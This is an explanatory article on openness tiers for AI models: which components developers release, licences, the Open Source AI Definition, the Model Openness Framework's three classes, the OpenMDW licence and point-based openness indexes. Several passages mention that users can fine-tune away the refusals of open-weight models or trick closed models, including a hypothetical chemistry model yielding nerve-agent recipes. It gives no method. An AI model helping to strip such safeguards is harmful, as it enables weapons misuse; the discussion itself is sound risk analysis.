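# Openness tiers for AI models and what they say about trust and safety

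## What a developer can release, and what openness is meant to show

An openness tier is a ranked class of AI models whose developers have published a set list of parts under licences that let other people use them. The parts include the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training code, the training data and the documentation. These tiers exist because "open source", which has a settled meaning for ordinary software, fits AI badly. Anyone who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it, change it and rebuild the program. But a language model comes out of a long training process, which leaves its developer with a dozen or more separate things to publish or keep.

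Governments, buyers and researchers care about a model's openness grade because they think outsiders can check the work of a company that hides little, and that a model outsiders can check deserves more trust. They may be right, but this reasoning combines four things that each need separate evidence: what a developer releases, what it only describes, what outsiders manage to verify, and how the model behaves in use.

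### From raw text to a running service

To build a chatbot, a laboratory first gathers text from web pages, books and computer code. Its engineers write programs that filter the text and cut it into tokens, the short fragments a model reads. The result is the pre-training dataset. Anyone who has that dataset can search it for private records, pirated books or the answers to public tests. Someone with only the processing code can see what the filters were supposed to remove and can run them on other text.

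The next stage, pre-training, is long and expensive. The engineers choose an architecture, the layout of the calculations, and the training code repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. Another team with the data, code and settings could in principle repeat the run, but few could afford to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some laboratories also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. Auditors who have neither checkpoints nor the training code struggle to trace when a bias entered the model, according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software.

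A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on smaller datasets of sample conversations and records of which answers human raters liked best. They also use this stage to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who reads the fine-tuning data can see which answers the developer rewarded.

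The finished weights matter most in practice. With inference code, the program that runs them, they are enough to use the model. In 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications and information agency of the US Department of Commerce, described the consequences of publishing them. Other people can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, such as teaching it a neglected language or removing the safeguards meant to stop harmful use. The developer can no longer monitor users or cut off their access. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to anyone, but nobody outside can watch for misuse.

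Finally, a developer can release evaluation data and code, which let outsiders rerun its tests. It can also publish a technical paper describing the training, a data sheet describing the dataset, and a model card giving the model's purpose, technical details and test results. These documents contain only what the developer chose to write down. A company can publish all of this material while keeping its weights private.

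Most people never use a model on its own. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) distinguished the model from the system around it, which may include a user interface, standing instructions to the model, usage logs and content filters. Their framework came out of a meeting of over 40 researchers and practitioners convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model but usually has to supply the rest of the system.

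Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted all these components by use into three groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks (data, evaluation results), and components that help them replicate it (training code, settings, a technical paper). The groups overlap, because nobody can replicate a model exactly without its full training data, which Solaiman filed under risk analysis. Solaiman also rated the replication components as high-risk for misuse, since people can adapt them to build harmful models.

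### Having the file and having permission

Putting a file online makes it available, but the licence determines what people who download it may lawfully do. Under a permissive open source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, they may use, change and pass on the material for nearly any purpose. Some open source licences add a share-alike condition, which requires modified versions to be released on the same terms. Some companies write their own licences. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users and bars people from using Llama to train competing models. Other licences include ethical or behavioural rules, which NTIA noted can be hard to enforce. A ban on harmful use may support a lawsuit against an identifiable company, but it does little to stop an anonymous user with a copy on a laptop.

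The legal basis for licensing model weights is uncertain, because software licences rely on copyright and a file of weights may not be copyrightable. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, an organisation that hosts open source projects, told TechTarget that such a file is "basically data". In May 2026 the foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework for AI models.

*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) points out that people with permission to download an open-weight model may still be unable to use it if they lack the computing power or interface to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience.

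These distinctions separate three terms that news coverage often swaps around:

- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds.
- An open source model must also come with enough other material, and enough legal freedom, for people to study, change and share it.
- A fully open model is one released with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training pipeline.

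The developer of a closed model withholds the weights and offers access, if at all, through its own service. The French catalogue QuelleIA listed 648 language models on 2 November 2026, of which 310 were open-weight and 241 closed, according to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*. Far fewer developers publish their training data than release their weights.

### The Open Source AI Definition

On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It is based on four freedoms taken from free software: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To grant those freedoms, a developer must supply what programmers call the preferred form for making modifications. For AI, the group decided this means the parameters (weights and other settings), the complete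 code for training and running the system, and "data information".

The requirement on training data caused the trouble. A developer may describe the data instead of publishing it, in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must explain where all the data came from, including data it cannot share, and how it selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list the public data and any data available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find them.

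In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative defends its choice not to require developers to release all their training data. It argues that the law often lets developers train on data, such as medical records, that they may not share. Indigenous knowledge often has protections that conflict with open sharing, and a text in the public domain in one country may still be protected in another. Requiring all the data would limit open source AI to models trained on freely shareable data, which the group thinks would be a tiny niche. The group also argues that training data is not source code. Engineers do not necessarily go back to the original data to change a finished model, and volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for modification than the data.

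Free-software advocates were unpersuaded. Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, wrote in the week of the definition's release that the official meaning of "open source" now differed significantly from what most software freedom advocates believe. Kuhn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, set out the argument for treating data as source, along with the legal objections. The argument is that the weights encode statistical properties of the data, so the data plays the part that source code plays in a program.

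Much of the disagreement depends on whether one means the freedom to modify a model or the freedom to study it. The Open Source Initiative has the better case on modification, since fine-tuning works without the original dataset. Its critics have the better case on study, because a description of a filter can't show whether a particular patient's record or exam question got through, and a "substantially equivalent" system still has different weights. The initiative's explanation of its definition is also imprecise. It says that freely shareable training data "must be shared", but the definition requires only descriptions and listings, and Clubic found no clause that obliges a developer to publish the dataset.

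The Open Source Initiative reported that when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed, including Pythia from the research collective EleutherAI and OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, would probably have passed under a different licence. The initiative described the results as a learning exercise, and it does not certify models.

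"Open source" and "fully open" overlap but don't mean the same thing. BLOOM's developers released its weights, data and code but restricted how people may use them, so the model is fully open in its components but not open source. Conversely, a hospital could release a model that meets the open source definition without releasing the patient records used to train it.

Openwashing means calling a model open or open source while withholding important components or permissions. Smith and colleagues write that developers do it to influence regulators and customers. The standard example is Llama 2, whose weights and architecture Meta released under restrictive terms. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) recorded that accusations of openwashing reached the mainstream press.

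The 2024 definition has probably not settled anything. Smith and colleagues treat it as an influential reference point, but OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, concluded that it did not gain support and that people now talk about open weights and "AI openness" instead. TechTarget reported that in June 2026 the G7 digital ministers called for a shared vocabulary and rejected a simple split between open and closed. The same month, the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship whose work includes building consensus on what the label means.

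### From a yes-or-no label to levels

Basdevant and colleagues found that people had defined openness as a binary, a score or a gradient. The gradient comes largely from Solaiman, who laid out six levels based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. Later schemes that rank models, such as the three-class Model Openness Framework, share its basic idea.

Solaiman's most closed level covered systems that nobody outside the developer could use, such as Google's image generator Imagen. The next level was staged release. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, using the time to study possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. The remaining levels were hosted access through a website or app, access through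 an API (a channel by which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable models, and fully open systems, where Solaiman placed BLOOM. Wider access makes audits and outside research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman framed this as a tension between concentrating power in a few rich companies and limiting harm, and did not name one right level for every system.

Bengio and colleagues give a current version with seven levels.

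| Level | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
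| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Run it and inspect how it was made, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open, with no use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), going by the Open Source Initiative's check |

The newer table sensibly omits staged release, which is a timetable rather than a kind of access. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages and ended up downloadable. BLOOM has dropped a level, though what its makers released hasn't changed, because the licence affects a model's rank in the newer table but not in Solaiman's. A model's rank therefore depends partly on what the scheme's designer chose to count.

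A single ladder also omits some kinds of release. A developer might give weights only to vetted researchers, which is a form of restricted release. Solaiman treated such gating as a separate choice that can apply to hosted, API or downloadable models. A developer that published its data but withheld its weights would not fit any row.

### What the grade is supposed to be evidence of

Arguments about openness rely heavily on the terms safety, reliability, transparency and trustworthiness. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and as reliable if it consistently does its job under the conditions for which its makers designed it. The glossary distinguishes institutional transparency, which is how much an organisation publicly discloses, for example about its data or safety measures, from algorithmic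 transparency, which is how far people can know what produced a given output. Trustworthiness is best understood as a judgement that draws on all of these. A system is trustworthy for some purpose when the people who depend on it have good grounds to expect that it will serve that purpose without serious harm.

A model can be transparent and reliable without being safe. Suppose a university publishes a chemistry model with its weights, data, code and test results, and the model gives correct recipes for compounds almost every time. Once somebody removes its refusals, it also gives correct recipes for nerve agents. A drug chemist could reasonably trust its answers while a police force reasonably wished the university had not released the weights. If the university had offered the same model only through a service with identity checks and content filters, the risk would have been lower. This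 is why Basdevant and colleagues treat safety measures as belonging to the system and not to the model alone.

One disputed claim is that fuller release makes a model more trustworthy. The strongest argument for it, made by the Open Source Initiative, is that outsiders with the training code and full details of the data can audit a model for bias, trace a fault to its origin and help repair it, whereas those with only the weights have to guess. This is a serious advantage in medicine or lending, where errors can badly harm people. The initiative also expects openness to win public acceptance, but this is weaker support, since the public can accept a bad model. Bengio and colleagues say more cautiously that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone finds a flaw. The 2024 definition contains no safety requirement, and the Open Source Initiative calls responsible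 development "a separate conversation". If the claim is true, outsiders should find and fix more faults in models with higher grades, or those models should behave better in tests.

The other claim is that developers should restrict the release of some capabilities, chiefly those that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Once a model's weights are released, malicious users can fine-tune away its refusals, the developer cannot monitor those users, and nobody can recall the copies. In a closed service, the developer can patch a mistake for everyone. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can amount to a large increase in danger. They estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year, so hazards that appear in closed models may soon appear in open-weight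 ones.

Defenders of release reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do. NTIA acknowledged that users can trick closed models into harmful answers too, and Smith and colleagues cite work that traces many harms to how capable and widely available a model is, whether or not its weights are public. This is a strong argument against restricting a model whose equal is already online, but it is much weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no public model can, because releasing it would give people a new dangerous ability.

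If most of what helps outsiders check a model comes from its data, code and documents, and most of the danger comes from its weights, a developer could in principle publish a great deal about a hazardous model while withholding the weights. But without the weights, outsiders cannot confirm that the published material describes the model they are using.

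## The Model Openness Framework and its three classes

The Model Openness Framework turns the idea of levels into a formal ranking with entry requirements. White, Osborne and colleagues proposed it in *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) to counter openwashing, which they think happens partly because many developers do not realise that open source licences suit ordinary code better than they suit models. The group includes staff of the Linux Foundation and IBM and academics at Oxford and Columbia. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's arm for AI and data projects, later published a shorter rulebook, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification*, dated December 2024 and posted online in January 2025.

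White and colleagues complain that "open" has come to mean too many things. A company may use the word because its licence is permissive, because anyone can download the files, because it published extras such as datasets, or because what it published is thorough. They therefore distinguish completeness, which is the availability of a model's parts, from openness, which is the use of permissive licences on those parts. Each component is either open or not, as with ordinary software, and only completeness comes in degrees. Neither term measures thoroughness, so a thin model card can count for as much as a careful one.

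### Seventeen components

The framework lists 17 components of a model's development and sorts them into three classes. Class III, called Open Model, is the entry level. Class II, Open Tooling, requires everything in Class III and adds five components, mostly code. Class I, Open Science, requires everything in Class II and adds five more, including the training data.

| Class | Component | Licence the framework accepts |
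|---|---|---|
| III | Model architecture (as code) | Approved open source licence |
| III | Final weights | Open data licence preferred; approved open source licence allowed |
| III | Technical report or research paper | Open content licence |
| III | Evaluation results | Open content licence |
| III | Model card | Open content licence |
| III | Data card | Open content licence |
| III | Sample outputs (optional) | None needed |
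| II | Training, validation and testing code | Approved open source licence |
| II | Inference code | Approved open source licence |
| II | Evaluation code | Approved open source licence |
| II | Evaluation data | Open data or content licence |
| II | Supporting libraries and tools | Approved open source licence |
| I | Research paper | Open content licence |
| I | Datasets | Any licence, or none |
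| I | Data preprocessing code | Approved open source licence |
| I | Intermediate checkpoints | Open data licence preferred |
| I | Model metadata (optional) | Open data licence |

A data card briefly describes what a dataset contains and why and how its makers collected it. Excluding the two optional components, Class III requires six components, Class II eleven and Class I fifteen. Developers do not have to write a separate document for each component. For example, a research paper can replace the technical report and also contain the evaluation results.

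The specification puts the same 17 components in the same classes as the paper, although White and colleagues write "16" in a few places. Unlike the paper, it explicitly lets developers put the data card inside the model card. White and colleagues require a configuration file, which is a machine-readable list of the released components and their licences. LF AI & Data says it only recommends one, though a leftover "must" in the specification contradicts this. White and colleagues describe supporting libraries as optional in their account of Class II but do not mark them as optional in their table. The specification requires developers to release any libraries they wrote themselves.

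Each class, from III up to I, lets people do more with a model than the one before. According to LF AI & Data, a Class III release allows anyone to use the model, fine-tune it and build products on it. It need not contain inference code, so users may have to find or write the program that runs the weights. White and colleagues accept that Class III lacks the transparency needed to confirm all of a developer's claims. Class II lets outsiders study the training process and rerun the developer's tests, but they still cannot see what text the model learned from. Class I adds the data, the code that cleaned it, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. LF AI & Data expects this to be enough to audit the model fully and reproduce "a similar model", though it does not promise an identical one.

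Class I is close to what this field calls a fully open model. The Open Source AI Definition requires training code, which Class III does not, so a Class III model can fail the definition. A model can also meet the definition without reaching Class I, because the definition accepts a description of the data and Class I requires the data itself.

### One missing document

Each class includes the requirements of the class below it, so a model that fails Class III, the lowest, gets no class at all. Suppose a start-up releases only the six required Class III components, all under accepted licences: the architecture code, the weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card. Its model is Class III. A university then releases a similar model with 16 of the framework's 17 components, including all its training data, all its code, its intermediate checkpoints and a research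 paper, but no data card. The university's model gets no class, because Class III requires a data card.

The university could probably fix this in a day by adding a few paragraphs to the model card about the dataset's contents and origins, which would move the model from no class to Class I. Until then, the ranking would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of how much outsiders can learn about a model. Researchers can work out most of a data card's statistics from the full dataset, but they can't rebuild the dataset from the card.

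A class also may not show how much a developer has released beyond the minimum. A company that meets Class II and publishes its training data, but not its intermediate checkpoints, stays in Class II alongside companies that publish no data.

White and colleagues still think classes are more meaningful than a calculated index, because classes guide developers towards the components that matter at each stage. Their view is reasonable because a class works as a guarantee. Someone who picks a correctly labelled Class II model knows that the training code is available. A score of 70% on an index could come from many different combinations of components, and a developer could raise it by publishing documents that are easy to release while withholding the data. Point-based indexes have this weakness, but they give partial credit, which the university in the example doesn't get under the class system.

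### What counts as an open licence

LF AI & Data defines an open licence as one that allows unrestricted use, study, modification and redistribution for any purpose. The licence must also suit the type of material. Code needs a software licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Documents need an open content licence, ideally CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. Weights should preferably carry an open data licence, and the framework recommends the Linux Foundation's own CDLA-Permissive-2.0.

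The framework treats weights separately because they are data and most software licences do not mention data. White and colleagues worry that a developer could use this gap to demand royalties once many people depend on its model. They call this an untested legal grey area but still accept Apache 2.0 and MIT for weights. Some lawyers are less concerned. Richard Fontana, a commercial lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that Apache 2.0 is a good licence for weights because people already use it widely and understand it.

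Many developers publish models and datasets without a licence. White and colleagues cite a study of the Hugging Face Hub, a popular site for sharing models, in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had none. Under the framework, a model whose weights have no licence does not qualify for even the lowest class, however easy it is to download.

BLOOM fails instead because its developers released it under an OpenRAIL ("open and responsible AI") licence. Such licences let people use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses that the licence's writers consider harmful. Although BLOOM is at the most open level of Solaiman's gradient, White and colleagues call it "source-available", a software term for code that people can obtain but may not use freely. They count EleutherAI's language model GPT-J as open because it has an Apache 2.0 licence.

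A licence restriction meant to reduce harm therefore disqualifies a model from every class. BLOOM gets no class despite its published data and code, while a company can reach Class III with weights, architecture code and four documents. The rule does have a practical purpose. White and colleagues point out that users must fully understand such restrictions before they agree to them, and a business that combines dozens of components would have to check each one. Still, the framework gives developers no credit for banning harmful uses. Such a ban will not stop criminals, but it can keep law-abiding companies, which do follow licences, away from uses that are legal but harmful.

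A Class I developer must provide its training datasets, but unlike the other components, they may carry any licence or none. White and colleagues contradict this in their list of limitations, where they write that data needs an open licence, but their licence table and the later specification both accept unlicensed data. The exemption probably exists because most of the text in a large web dataset belongs to other people, and the developer has no right to license it. This makes the rules lopsided, because a model would be disqualified by a model card that forbids commercial copying but not by a huge unlicensed collection of other people's articles.

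Outsiders can inspect unlicensed data, but they may have no legal permission to pass it on. Developers may also link to raw datasets online instead of providing copies, provided they publish the preprocessing code. This saves a lot of storage, but web pages change and disappear, so an auditor who follows the links later may get different data.

The framework is less clear about releases that mix open and restrictive licences. Suppose a company releases all the Class III components under open licences and adds training code that only non-commercial users may run. White and colleagues write that a model with incompatible licences cannot be classified, but elsewhere they tell developers to leave such components out of the configuration file, which suggests that the code would count as missing and the model would stay in Class III. They also allow a developer to remove a component and accept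 a lower class. Treating the code as missing is the more sensible reading, because on the strictest reading the company could improve its standing by taking its training code offline, which would defeat the framework's purpose.

### A grade that developers give themselves

Developers classify their own models, without a central authority. A developer lists everything it has released, matches each item to a component, checks the licences and declares the highest class whose requirements it meets. The Model Openness Tool, a website that White and colleagues built, automates most of this. The developer picks a licence for each component from a menu, and the tool treats any component left blank as unreleased. It then gives the class as a number from 1 to 3, with 1 the best. White and colleagues call this number an "openness score", although they prefer classes to indexes.

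The tool also sorts the components into three groups: released with a valid licence, released with an invalid licence, and unreleased. This breakdown is often more useful than the class. In the earlier example, visitors to the university's page could see the model's 16 published components even though it had no class. Developers can add their results to a public catalogue and copy a badge into their project's page, and users can look models up in the catalogue before deciding which to adopt.

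All of this depends on what the developer enters. White and colleagues say they rely on developers to be honest and on other people to file disputes when a model looks misrepresented. The only penalty they mention is damage to the developer's reputation.

Disputes will catch a dead link to the training code or a licence that forbids commercial use more easily than a gap in the training data. An outsider would struggle to notice that a published dataset lacks a tenth of the text used to train the model. Licensing errors can also arise from fine-tuning. White and colleagues report that people release fine-tuned versions of restrictively licensed models under Apache 2.0, which the law does not permit. The configuration file has a field for the original model's name, but the framework does not try to verify a model's provenance.

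### Trust without safety tests

White and colleagues say early in their paper, and again in the conclusion, that they hope the framework will help to create "a more open, accountable, and trustworthy ecosystem". But they also list subjects that the framework does not address, including AI safety, bias, fairness, performance testing, security, privacy, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and even trustworthiness. LF AI & Data copied the list into the specification.

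Both statements can be true if a class is only a means to trust. White and colleagues accept that a model's class doesn't reflect how it functions, and that bias, safety problems and other harms remain a concern. Like the Open Source Initiative, they reply that open models and data let outsiders audit a model, for example to find out how personal information leaked into its answers. To show that openness helps people find faults, they cite the 2024 XZ attack, in which the open source community exposed a backdoor that someone had planted in a widely used compression program.

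This reply works much better for Class I than for Class III, because tracing a bias or a leak usually requires the training data. A Class III developer gets a badge for openness without releasing the material that the best audits need. The comparison with XZ is also imperfect, because a programmer can find a backdoor by reading source code, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Even a Class I release only makes an audit possible and doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry one out or that it will find the fault.

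Every class requires developers to publish test results, but the results may concern any property of the model. A developer could reach Class I by publishing mathematics scores and releasing everything else on the list, without ever testing whether the model helps people make weapons.

The rules may even discourage developers from reporting such tests. A developer that writes its own benchmark must publish it in full and release the raw outputs of its evaluations under an open licence. This is sensible for a mathematics test, because others can then check the marking. But a good test of whether a model can give working instructions for a nerve agent contains dangerous questions and may produce dangerous answers. A developer that followed the rule literally would have to publish this material, leave the test out of its results or give up its class. The rule needs an exception for hazardous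 evaluations, but neither the paper nor the specification has one.

The Model Openness Framework also gives no credit for safeguards around the model, such as content filters, because it excludes the components that serve a model to users. The framework from the Columbia University and Mozilla meeting is more cautious. In Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, one of its co-authors explains that it deliberately does not prescribe one correct level of openness for every system, and that developers and regulators should weigh the trade-offs case by case. White and colleagues, by contrast, call Class I "the gold standard". Class I is a reasonable goal for a weather model, but for a model with a hazardous capability, this amounts to advice to publish everything, and the Model Openness Framework never recommends stopping at a lower class.

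### OpenMDW and the wait for approval

Some academic researchers who wanted to adopt the framework had trouble telling which licence text belonged with which part of their release, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a message from the Linux Foundation to the Open Source Initiative's licence reviewers. This difficulty was one motive for OpenMDW, a single licence for a whole release that the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation published in 2025.

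OpenMDW applies to a model and any data, code and documents its developer provides with it. The licence gives people permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law to use these materials however they like, as long as they keep the licence text and relevant notices when they pass anything on. It puts no conditions on a model's outputs and, unlike OpenRAIL, bans no uses. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* says that people should be free to modify, study and redistribute models "for any purpose". Caldeira (2025), Red Hat's chief technology officer for the Asia-Pacific region, presented OpenMDW as a simpler way to meet the framework's licensing requirements.

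White and colleagues called OpenMDW "the first permissive open license for AI models" in the abstract of the 2025 version of *The Model Openness Framework*, presented at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Developers had been releasing models under the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences for years, so the claim could only be true of licences designed for models.

A release under OpenMDW may still be very incomplete. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses*, a lawyer's summary, notes that the licence covers whatever a developer provides but does not require it to release every component. A company that releases only a model's weights under OpenMDW gives users broad permission to use them, but the model does not qualify for any of the framework's classes. The licence also makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights, so attaching OpenMDW to a dataset of copied news articles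 does not make the dataset safer to redistribute.

Companies have nonetheless taken up the licence quickly. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA planned to use version 1.1 for future releases of four model families, including Nemotron. By 31 August, the count on the project's own website had reached 48 groups of models and releases from 12 groups of publishers (OpenMDW, 2026). Dolan also lists IBM, ByteDance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as adopters. These figures indicate the licence's popularity among developers, but not how many of their models would qualify for one of the framework's three classes.

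The Linux Foundation at first called OpenMDW "open source" without asking the Open Source Initiative to approve it, as Behlendorf (2025) pointed out in *OpenMDW license* about a month after the release. The framework's specification requires an approved licence for code, including the architecture code that every class needs. Under a strict reading, a release that uses only OpenMDW cannot reach even Class III until the initiative approves the licence. The specification allows "some flexibility" for equivalent licences, so a lenient reader might accept OpenMDW. The licence therefore does not clearly satisfy the framework's rules, even though the Linux Foundation wrote it partly to make the framework easier to adopt.

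Dolan submitted version 1.1 for approval on 13 August 2026. Within an hour, *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026) raised a concern about its termination clause. Under that clause, anyone who sues claiming that the licensed materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. The clause in version 1.0 covered only patent claims. Fontana gave the example of a programmer who sues because they believe that a model infringes the copyright in their work. The programmer would also lose the right to use any ordinary Python code that came with the model. Fontana knew of no approved licence that worked this way.

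Dolan replied the next day that people should not rely on a licence to use something while telling a court that it is unlawful. When Apache 2.0 came out in 2004, the realistic threat to software developers was a patent claim, but AI model developers are more likely to face copyright claims. Dolan listed older approved licences that also end all of a user's rights after a patent suit, and suggested that only the copyright trigger was new. A lawsuit about a model's outputs alone would not trigger the clause, and someone who had never used the model would lose nothing by suing.

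These limits address much of the objection, but not all of it. Many authors who object to AI training could sue without giving up anything they use. But a programmer who uses the model and sues on the grounds that its weights contain an unlawful copy of their code would lose access on filing, before any court had ruled. Whether that is fair depends on whether one sees the claim as an attack on the licensed work, as Dolan treats it, or as a defence of the programmer's own work, as many open source programmers would see it.

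The Open Source Initiative has little precedent for reviewing AI model licences. Dolan was not aware of any earlier submission, but the initiative's board minutes from December 2025 describe the ModelGo licences, by then in their third revision, as the first "serious" open source AI licence it had received. A participant in the same review thread, *For Approval*, explained that the initiative judges AI licences against both its general definition of open source and its 2024 AI definition. The argument continued for weeks, and the initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages, most of them about OpenMDW. The analyst firm RedMonk reviewed the state of open-weight licensing on 3 September, and the Japanese technology site @IT, summarising that review, described the prospects for approval as unclear. In the meantime, a developer that wants a secure place in the framework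 can use Apache 2.0 or MIT for its code and OpenMDW for the rest.

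## Point scores for openness and how they rate the same models

Unlike the Model Openness Framework, a point score gives partial credit. The designer of the score lists what a developer could release, awards points for each item and usually adds them up, so a model with no data card loses a point or two instead of dropping out of its class.

Three schemes that score openness have rated some of the same language models. An academic group published a taxonomy in 2024, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has run an Openness Index since December 2025. Their ratings differ for several well-known models, mostly because of specific rules about licences, data and documents.

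### Five questions about a licence

In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) rated 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023. They chose the models mainly for their influence, measured by academic citations, downloads and a chatbot ranking based on user votes. They split each model into 12 components: the code and data for three stages of training, the code and data for general and safety evaluations, the inference code, and the weights together with the architecture.

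Each component gets a level from 1 (not released) to 5 (released without restrictions). Code levels carry the letter C and data levels the letter D, and weights count as data. To place a component between the extremes, Eiras and colleagues give it one point for each of five things its licence may allow: using it for research, using it commercially, modifying it in any way, claiming copyright in work made from it, and publishing that work under a different licence.

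| Points | Restrictions | Code level | Data level | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | High | C2 | D3 | Licence of Meta's OPT weights (1 point) |
| 2–3 | Moderate | C3 | D3 | Llama 2 licence (3 points) |
| 4 | Slight | C4 | D4 | RAIL, the type of licence on BLOOM's weights (4 points) |
| 5 | None | C5 | D5 | MIT and Apache 2.0 |

The data scale has no separate level for highly restrictive licences, because Eiras and colleagues use D2 for access through a paid API. As a result, OPT's weights, which people may use only for research, share level D3 with Llama 2's weights, which most companies may use commercially. GPT-4's weights are at D2 because customers could pay to send the model requests, although nobody outside OpenAI can download the weights.

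Every licence in the paper's licence table falls into the band that its points require, but the model ratings are less consistent. Creative Commons' CC BY-SA licence, which isn't in the table, should get four points because it fails the fifth question by requiring people to publish modified versions on the same terms. The pre-training data and weights of Stability AI's StableLM both have this licence, but Eiras and colleagues rate the data D4 and the weights D5. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a longer version of the paper that extends the list to 45 models, moves the data up to D5, although by the paper's own test the weights should have moved down instead.

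In the longer version, every permission is worth one point, so licences with different restrictions can get the same score. Cohere's licence for its Command R models forbids commercial use but lets people modify the models freely. The licence for Llama 2 and Llama 3 limits modification but allows commercial use for services with up to 700 million monthly users. Both licences score three, although a start-up that wanted to sell a product could use the Llama models but not the Command R models.

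Eiras and colleagues did not turn the levels into an overall score. Their table works better as a profile of what each developer tends to release. Of the 40 models, 23 had downloadable weights, 18 of them without licence restrictions. No developer had published code for alignment, the last stage of training, in which developers adapt a model to human preferences. Describing a component without releasing it does not affect its level. The papers on Falcon and GLM-130B explain the training in detail and the GPT-4 report does not, but all three models get C1 for pre-training code because none of their developers released it.

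### The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index gives more weight to description. It is a non-profit project that grew out of Opening Up ChatGPT, a 2023 table of chatbots. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), compare openness to press freedom, which has several separate parts even though countries can be ranked on it. They sort the features of a release into three categories.

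| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | Base model's training data; finished model's training data; base model's weights; finished model's weights; training code |
| Documentation | Code documentation; hardware description; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; data sheet |
| Access | Packaged release; API; licences |

This table has 14 features, the same number given in the project's description of itself. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld counted 15 when they launched the site in February 2025, and the filters of the European Open Source AI Index in August 2026 list only 12, omitting the packaged release and the API. A score quoted from the index therefore needs a date.

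Contributors answer a question about each feature, grade it as open, partial or closed, and link to the evidence, according to a copy of the project's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *European Open Source AI Index main database*. For training code, they ask whether the developer made the source code for data processing, training and fine-tuning "comprehensively" available. For licences, they ask whether licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cover the whole project, including the data. Outsiders can propose corrections, so a developer can dispute the grade for a specific feature.

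An earlier version of the table gave one point for each open feature and half a point for each partially open one. OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 12.5 out of 14, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 12. The current site lists the models in order of openness without showing their scores, which are available as a download.

With equal points, a packaged release that saves programmers a few minutes counts as much as the whole pre-training dataset. Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *MusGO* when they adapted the framework to models that generate music. They surveyed 110 people connected with music information research, who gave code, data and model weights a median relevance of 5 out of 5, and packages and APIs a 3. *MusGO* therefore counts the first group double and uses the second only to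 break ties. Its score is meant only for ranking models. This is an improvement on equal points, but the weighting now depends on who is surveyed, and most respondents were male academics in Europe and North America.

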